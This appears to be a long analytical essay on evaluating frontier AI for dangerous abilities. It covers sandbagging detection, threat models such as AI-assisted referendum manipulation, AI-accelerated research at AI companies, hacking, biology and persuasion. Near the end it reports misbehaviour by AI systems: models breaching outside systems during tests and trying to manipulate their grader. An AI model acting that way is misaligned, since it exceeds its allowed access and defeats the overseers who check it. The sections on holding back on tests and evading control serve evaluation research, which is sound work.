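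Evaluators need ways to detect a system holding back that don't depend on expert judgement. Item response models and ratings of task demands predict how often a system should succeed, so a run of failures on tasks that should be easy for it is suspicious. A score that jumps after very little further training is also suspicious, because a few examples can't teach much, so the system probably had the skill already. Neither check is likely to catch a system that holds back consistently on everything and keeps doing so during training.

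### Models that outsiders don't see

Outside testers usually measure public models, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November 2026. By then Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one, according to Rodriguez. It had finished training the first in July, according to The Indian Express. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a four-month lead has a horizon about twice as long.

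Leaving out internal models can also change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that public models alone could suggest that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. With internal models included, the estimated pace since October 2025 is about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

Early access for outside testers only partly closes this gap. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR did see internal results at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence.

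### Checking a published claim

If a company claims that its system can do something, leaks and faulty scoring are the main concerns. A claim that it can't do something dangerous needs good answers to nearly all of these questions:

- Which version did the testers use, and does the developer have a stronger one?
- What tools, instructions and background information did the system have?
- Did the testers remove refusals, and did they try further training?
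- How many attempts did it get, did it learn which ones were right, and was one success enough?
- How much did each attempt cost, and was the score still rising at the highest budget?
- Did they test one copy or a team, and how large was the team?
- Could the questions have leaked, and how did the system do on new, private ones?
- How did the testers count cheating, and how much would the score change under another rule?
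- What did they do to detect test recognition and underperformance, and could they read the system's reasoning?
- Who ran the test, and who could stop them from publishing the results?

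## Working out which superhuman abilities are dangerous

Someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous before testers can check a system for them. Chess engines have been superhuman for about twenty years and have harmed no one, but a system only as good as a competent hacker could do great damage if ten thousand copies ran at once. Analysts connect abilities to harms with a threat model, which is a written account of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm and what each step requires.

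### From a harm to an ability

The analysis starts by specifying the type and size of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale but also counts severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. The choice of definition affects the rest of the analysis. For example, a stolen election might kill nobody and so fall outside OpenAI's definition.

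The analyst then writes out the route to the harm and lists what each step requires in skill, money, equipment, time and access. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this method. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The AI doesn't have to supply everything. Shevlane and colleagues note that the user, hired people or other AI systems can provide some of the skills.

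Testers next look for the step that people can't now pass. If the steps are independent, a plan's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. An attacker with a 90% chance of passing each of three steps and a 1% chance of passing a fourth has a 0.7% chance of completing the plan. An AI system that made the three easy steps certain would raise that chance to only 1%, but one that gave the attacker a 50% chance of passing the hard step would raise it to 36%. Testers should therefore concentrate on the ability that the hard step requires. OpenAI applies a similar filter by tracking only outcomes that attackers couldn't have achieved at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

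Finally, the analyst asks how far above human level a system must be to pass that step. Some plans fail for lack of staff, so running many copies of a human-level system would be enough. Others need a system that beats the best expert by a wide margin, and a few would fail however clever the system was.

### A worked case: reversing a referendum

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google's threshold for harmful manipulation by models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Suppose a small group wants to reverse a national referendum through private conversations between voters and an AI system. The figures in this example are invented.

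Twenty million people will vote, and without interference one side will win by 51% to 49%. Its lead is 400,000 votes, and each voter who switches closes the gap by two, so the group has to switch just over 200,000 voters. To do that, it must reach supporters of the leading side, hold their attention, change their minds, make the change last until voting day and avoid exposure.

If a skilled human persuader switches one voter in every 50 half-hour conversations, a small group that wants to switch 200,000 votes needs 10 million conversations, or 5 million hours of work. In a campaign of 500 working hours per person, that takes 10,000 persuaders. A small group can't hire that many people, let alone keep them quiet. Copies of an AI system would solve this problem, even if the system were no more persuasive than a person.

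The group would then have trouble reaching enough people, because 10 million conversations means half an hour with nearly every supporter of the leading side. If it reaches fewer, the system has to be more persuasive:

| Opponents reached | Share who must switch | Compared with a skilled human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | the same |
| 2 million | 10% | 5 times |
| 1 million | 20% | 10 times |
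| 250,000 | 80% | 40 times |

A company whose chatbot already talks to most of the country could do this with a human-level persuader. A group with 250,000 contacts would have to convert four out of five opponents in half an hour, which may be impossible at any level of intelligence. The dangerous level of persuasion therefore depends on who is misusing the system and on how strong the opposition is. If the other campaign won back half of the switched voters, every percentage in the table would have to double, which the group with 250,000 contacts couldn't achieve.

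A secret campaign to sway voters would also need a very low rate of exposure. If one conversation in 100,000 led to public exposure, a campaign of a million conversations would have about one chance in 22,000 of staying secret. For an even chance, the exposure rate would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million. Exposure might not stop the campaign, but it would let the authorities warn voters or repeat the vote.

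Under this threat model, testers should measure how many people change their minds after half an hour with the system and compare that with skilled human persuaders. They should ask the same people again weeks later, because a change that fades before voting day is useless to the group. They should also record how often people become suspicious. A test of how convincing readers find the system's essays would not measure how many people change their minds or how often they become suspicious.

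### Which abilities to examine first

Analysts can't examine every ability in this much detail, so they need criteria for ranking them. The most important are the size of the harm and whether it can be undone. Regulators can tighten the rules after a billion-dollar mistake, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or can't feasibly be remedied.

How much an AI system's attack speed matters depends on how quickly defenders respond. If a system turns a newly discovered software flaw into an attack in a day, and the software's owners take 30 days to install a fix, they are exposed for 29 days. A system that needed only an hour would add less than a day of exposure. Once attackers are much faster than defenders, speeding up fixes reduces exposure more than slowing down attacks would.

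Some abilities help defenders about as much as attackers. A software company can run a hacking system on its own code and fix the flaws before anyone else finds them, though OpenAI warns that automated attacks could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders are worse off in biology because, although one AI system might design both a new pathogen and a vaccine, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease spread.

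An ability is also more dangerous if a system can use it to gain other abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a system with strong AI research skills could build its own social skills, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter. Members of the group pointed out that a system could also start with other abilities, using persuasion to recruit AI researchers or hacking to get the money to pay them.

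The fewer things an ability requires before it can cause harm, the fewer chances defenders have to intervene. Hacking takes little more than a computer and a connection, while building a weapon takes materials, equipment and skilled people. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm.

Finally, analysts should ask whether an ability would be dangerous if many copies of a model had it at only human level. Such an ability can become dangerous before any test shows superhuman quality. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

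The table gives a rough judgement of four abilities by these criteria, leaving out speed, which varies too much from case to case.

| Ability | Can people undo the harm? | Does defence gain as much? | Does it unlock others? | What else does it need? | Are human-level copies enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Often | Nearly, if fixes go out fast | Yes, through stolen money and computers | Very little | Yes |
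| Designing biological weapons | No | No | Hardly | A laboratory and skilled hands | For known agents, perhaps; for new ones, probably not |
| Persuasion | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, through human helpers | Access to many people | Yes, with enough access |
| AI research | Not if people lose control | Unclear | Yes, possibly all of them | A great deal of computing power | Probably |

No ability is the worst on every criterion, so a total score would depend on how the criteria are weighted, as it does for general capability. A regulator would do better to rule out abilities that can cause only small harms, then use the other criteria to decide which of the rest to test first. Otherwise, an ability that can cause only small, reversible harms could rank near the top because it looks dangerous on the other criteria.

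### What the main lists contain

Bostrom described six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is much harder than beating the best expert. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote the first widely used list of dangerous capabilities, with nine entries. Google was testing its models for several of them by the end of that year, according to *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on those models. Anthropic published the first company framework for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

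| Kind of ability | Bostrom, 2014 | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | AI development | AI self-improvement | Machine learning research |
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Cybersecurity | Cyber |
| Making weapons | Part of technology research | Weapons acquisition | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological (research only) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
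| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | None | Harmful manipulation |
| Planning | Strategizing | Political strategy; long-horizon planning | Long-range autonomy (research only) | No separate category |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation | Part of autonomous replication (research only) | No separate category |
| Evading control | Part of hacking and manipulation | Situational awareness; self-proliferation | Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication (research only) | Stealth and situational awareness |

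"Research only" marks abilities for which OpenAI is still developing threat models or tests, or which could weaken its safeguards without directly causing harm. Anthropic (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. All the lists include AI research and weapons, and they differ most over persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the removal, accepting that dealing with persuasion is partly up to society but denying that this excuses the company. Google added harmful manipulation to its list five months later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes it, and OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with that code.

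OpenAI's criteria make persuasion hard to include, because a slow shift in public opinion is neither immediate nor clearly impossible to remedy. OpenAI also tracks only abilities that tests can measure. This is practical, because safeguards won't be triggered if no test can detect that a model has crossed a threshold. But an ability that nobody knows how to measure can still be dangerous, so the research categories are useful only if somebody is building the missing tests.

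Government misuse gets less attention. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) included lie detection and the analysis of intercepted signals and images among the strategic abilities that AI might bring, and warned that advanced lie detection could help make totalitarian rule robust. The company categories above include neither ability. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, because testing a model reveals less about them.

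The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in under three years. One revision clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the speed of AI progress, not just the productivity of researchers, who could work twice as fast and still have to wait for computing power. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

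### Autonomy, generality and high capability together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He writes that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and that a system that did so could replace people altogether.

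His argument depends on what people can predict. A chess program makes moves that nobody foresees, but everybody knows it will only play chess. People may not foresee which fields a general system can work in or what kinds of action it will take. If the system is also autonomous, nobody checks each action beforehand, and if it is highly capable, an unwanted action is more likely to succeed.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives examples of systems with only one of the three properties: an auction bot that bids by itself, a small language model that can discuss anything, and AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly. Aguirre considers these the least problematic. He thinks systems with two of the properties need much more care, and he would ban building systems that have all three at a superhuman level. He would back this ban with tiers of regulation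 and limits on computing.

This is a better account of how people might lose control of AI than of how they might misuse it. A program that only designed toxins would be neither general nor autonomous, but a chemist using it could supply both qualities. Aguirre recognises this risk too. Somebody who wants chemical weapons today has to find and persuade a team of chemists, and Aguirre would restrict the public release of tools that could replace that team.

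Tests also need to cover combinations of abilities. OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy could get around the safeguards that the company uses to control every other risk. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once. The nine capabilities they list form 502 combinations of two or more, too many to test separately, so testers need some long, open-ended tasks in which a system can use any of its abilities.

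### Whether a list can cover the danger

OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. There may be countless routes to disaster, but many share the same few difficult steps. A system that runs on a server, for example, needs money, more computers or human help before it can do much in the world. Tests of hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation can therefore give warning of plans nobody has imagined. A list of dangerous capabilities also helps people choose safeguards. If a model is dangerous in biology, its developer can restrict that knowledge and leave the rest of the model available, whereas a limit on general capability would also hold back systems that might cure diseases.

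People who think general capability is itself the hazard reply that a list can contain only what its writers can think of. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves, because predicting the moves would take a grandmaster's skill. Bostrom's point about skills that produce other skills adds to the worry, since a system that lacks an ability when tested might acquire it later. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 developed many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted. On this view, low scores on every listed ability are weak evidence of safety if the system is far better than people at learning and planning in general.

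Both sides can cite a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Much of the work on misuse assumes that a malicious user first obtains a released model, but these breaches didn't require that. Still, hacking was on all the lists, and OpenAI's 2025 framework had mentioned that a model might get past its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The OpenAI breach is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards than of an incomplete list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

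A regulator can use both general benchmarks and assessments of specific dangerous capabilities. Google uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether an updated model needs a new assessment of its dangerous capabilities. Analysts could also look for new threat models after a large rise in general capability, because the new system may be able to complete a step that the previous one couldn't.

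### What intelligence alone may be unable to do

Sceptics doubt that much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that a large increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared did not bring much greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison.

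Some members of the reading group thought that humans became powerful more by passing knowledge from one generation to the next than through raw intelligence. Even if they are right, AI could still be dangerous, because AI systems can be copied with everything they have learned.

Physical work sets firmer limits. Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on thinking and 20% on waiting for experiments. A system that thought 100 times as fast would finish the project only 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times as fast. Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments, but some would usually remain. Economies have similar limits. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek expect that any explosive growth would eventually run into shortages of something like land or energy, though it could last for some time first.

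Institutions can also resist a system's attempts to gain power. When the reading group discussed a trading system that might acquire much of the world's wealth, one member argued that the world would close the stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them. Another worried that a system working through an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or an army, might gain too much power before anyone stopped it.

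These limits constrain some abilities much more than others. They should slow down a weapons project that needs a factory, but they offer little protection against hacking. They also limit speed more than harm, since attackers working only five times as fast could still overwhelm defenders who haven't sped up. The sceptics' case is most useful in a threat model, where an analyst can ask which physical or institutional step would stop a particular plan, as the need for access to voters did in the referendum.

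### Evidence that would favour each view

Testers could examine the dispute over lists by giving a capable system a harmful goal in a sealed simulation, after analysts had written down every route they expected it to take. If the system succeeded in 60 independent trials and never used an unlisted route, the true share of its successes that used unlisted routes would probably be below 5%. That would favour the list, at least for systems of that ability in similar situations. If stronger systems used unlisted routes increasingly often, that would favour the view that general capability is the hazard. Investigators could also count how often unlisted routes were used in real incidents.

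Knowing how closely dangerous abilities follow general capability would also help regulators. If systems with the same general score differ widely in hacking ability, a regulator needs separate hacking tests. If the general score predicts hacking ability almost as well as those tests do, it can give early warning of that ability and perhaps of related skills that nobody has listed.

Researchers could test the sceptics' claim by giving several generations of systems the same real task, with the same money, equipment and access, and checking whether results on the task stop improving while test scores keep rising. A plateau would support the sceptics, provided each system had performed as well as it could. The finding would apply only to the resources used in the experiment, because a system later given a laboratory or ten times the money might get past the plateau.

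## What tests have found for each candidate ability

A system that speeds up AI research can improve every other AI ability, including dangerous ones that nobody has listed. Testers have therefore studied this ability inside AI companies, which they have rarely done for hacking, biology, persuasion or planning.

### AI research, one task at a time

Companies test models on pieces of their own researchers' work. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

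In CoBench, another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is keeping Model 2 to itself. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. The company left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the scores are lower than they would be on a typical sample, and this probably lowered Mythos Preview's score the most. But the test doesn't measure how well a model notices problems, which is a large part of research, because people had already noticed every problem in it.

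The best models now match or beat specialists on well-defined tasks, as they did in METR's optimisation tasks and Sherburn's experiments. They don't yet exceed experts at the whole job, which includes work like designing evaluations, where METR found the models' efforts useless.

None of these tests measures how much faster a company works as a result. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

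### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect on Anthropic as a whole. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic turned down a few requests.

The main result METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 95% interval, presumably because it also allows for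 doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI links that speed-up to new training methods and to models doing more computing per answer. METR therefore had to look for the cause of Anthropic's speed-up as well as its size. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted, according to 80,000 Hours. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, and would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

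Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and the evidence that remains is suggestive. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

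The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and METR has good reason to be wary of such figures. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

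### How twelve can fit with two

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that AI could make researchers 12 times as productive while the company moves only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace of improvement, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods supplied two thirds of the old pace, 2.5 times as fast would be enough.

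Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the output of research grows with the square root of each:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because a lab that moves faster uses up its easy ideas faster.

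The match with the staff's 12 is encouraging but could be luck. Tripling research output would take 5.2 times the labour if labour counted for two thirds of output and computing for one third, but 27 times if the shares were reversed. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

Other researchers had expected far less. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold gain very unlikely if it meant that every employee did four hours of work in each hour. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, but after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong.

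### Objections to the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If we allow for the jump, the index has risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. This explains why METR didn't change its mind, but readers who have only the public evidence can't confidently tell whether the index has risen 1.4 times as fast as before or twice as fast.

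Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, and METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate may be too high. But METR nearly always got a figure around two when it repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking what he could against public data.

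The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can mark, so nobody knows whether AI's progress on messy work has sped up as much. METR thinks the index can also understate the speed-up. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster than before, yet in the same period AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

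Google's report shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without getting faster overall. This doesn't refute METR's report, because the companies use different models, different indices and probably different amounts of AI labour. Google's account has also shifted. The News International reports that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

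### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for crossing Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it had sustained before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. The pace can be either observed or expected. Anthropic would also cross the threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, but it doesn't think such a model is close.

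In its August report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of the time posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97, so Anthropic's statement was accurate, but the uncertainty in any such estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR complained that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers who worked on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't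 crossed the threshold by July.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. On the 2nd, it said in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed earlier accelerations only after they happened. METR published its study on the 5th, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On the 9th, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In a new filing the next day, it said it had determined that the company did, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second relied partly on a forecast.

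The published index result couldn't have settled the matter, because if we treat its uncertainty as a bell curve on a ratio scale, the chance that the index grew more than twice as fast as before is about 40%. The decision therefore rested on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public to trust the company and one outside group on a question that affects everyone.

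### From faster research to harm

Faster research does harm only indirectly, by making every dangerous ability arrive sooner and leaving less time to test each new model before the company uses it to build the next. Anthropic treats its threshold as an early warning of something much worse, which Mowshowitz quotes from the August report. In that scenario, AI research speeds itself up, and one year of it has the same effect as multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion.

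Whether a doubling leads to that depends on a feedback loop. Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The loop speeds up on its own only if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty without any increase in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and as more moderate evidence that the loop would then keep accelerating. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to block progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

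So far, AI has sped up work on other technologies much less. For the August report, Anthropic asked people in several fields how much AI was helping them. One robotics researcher put the gain at about 10%, and in biotechnology the slow physical work had kept the effect small. At least for now, the danger from this ability is mainly in AI development itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

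### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Testers measure hacking with exercises that contain planted flaws, such as the 71 that the UK AI Security Institute used, and by having models search for flaws in real software. Real software gives better evidence, because the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the program's maintainers can confirm it. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Security experts had been searching those programs for years. AI can therefore find more flaws than the best people, and find them faster, though a good human might have found any particular one with enough time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of these abilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup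 to Wall Street*.

Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Because the total is much larger, that steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The comparison is rough, because attackers may yet exploit some of this year's flaws and defenders don't detect every attack. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of damage, since one flaw can expose ten computers or a hundred million.

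Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Other software owners are further behind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

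Anthropic did much better with its own systems, where it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It could move staff to the job and didn't have to persuade anyone else to install the fixes. A volunteer who maintains a program has no staff to move and depends on users to install the fixes. The ability to find flaws helps defenders most when they own the software and have the staff to repair it, and it leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

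Some harm has already occurred without a human attacker. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to manipulate the system grading them, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. They caused little tangible damage. The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found 141,006 cases in which models under test had accidentally had internet access, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of this before. The rate is low, but it measures how often the models attacked outside systems, which may be far less often than they could have.

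Anthropic's August report does not list hacking as a separate category among its main threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd. But the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

### Biology

AI passed human experts on written tests some time ago. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) asked virologists how to fix problems with laboratory experiments in their own specialities. The virologists, who could use the internet, got 22% right on average, while OpenAI's o3 got 44%.

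Laboratory work also takes practice and manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether advice from AI makes up for inexperience. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

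AI may still have helped the participants in this trial. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. Detecting a doubling, from 6% to 12%, would take about 360 people in each group.

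The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on beginners. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, whose time horizons are over ten times as long. It provides no evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist, who matters more than a beginner when the concern is a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

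Testers can't test directly for the higher threshold, because that would mean asking somebody to build a new weapon. They rely instead on harmless tasks that need similar skills and on experts' opinions of a model's plans. In its August report, Anthropic narrowed the definition of this threshold to models that can stand in for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz accepts that as the main danger but worries about a model that helps in some other way.

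How much harm can come from a model's lead on written tests depends on materials and hands-on skill, and on whether the model answers the question. Companies use programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk for February from "very low" to "low" because it had learned that the earlier rating relied on incomplete protection. Its models had not become more capable in the meantime.

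### Persuasion

Testers have compared AI with top human performers most directly on persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, in which AI was superhuman at persuasion. It was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a questionnaire because people had to part with money.

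Covert persuasion over a longer period seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

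The hidden version may have failed partly because the subject seldom came up. A chatbot that often steered conversations towards a policy would have more chances to persuade, but its users would be more likely to notice. The 21 points may overstate the lasting effect of an open argument, since people can return to their old opinions.

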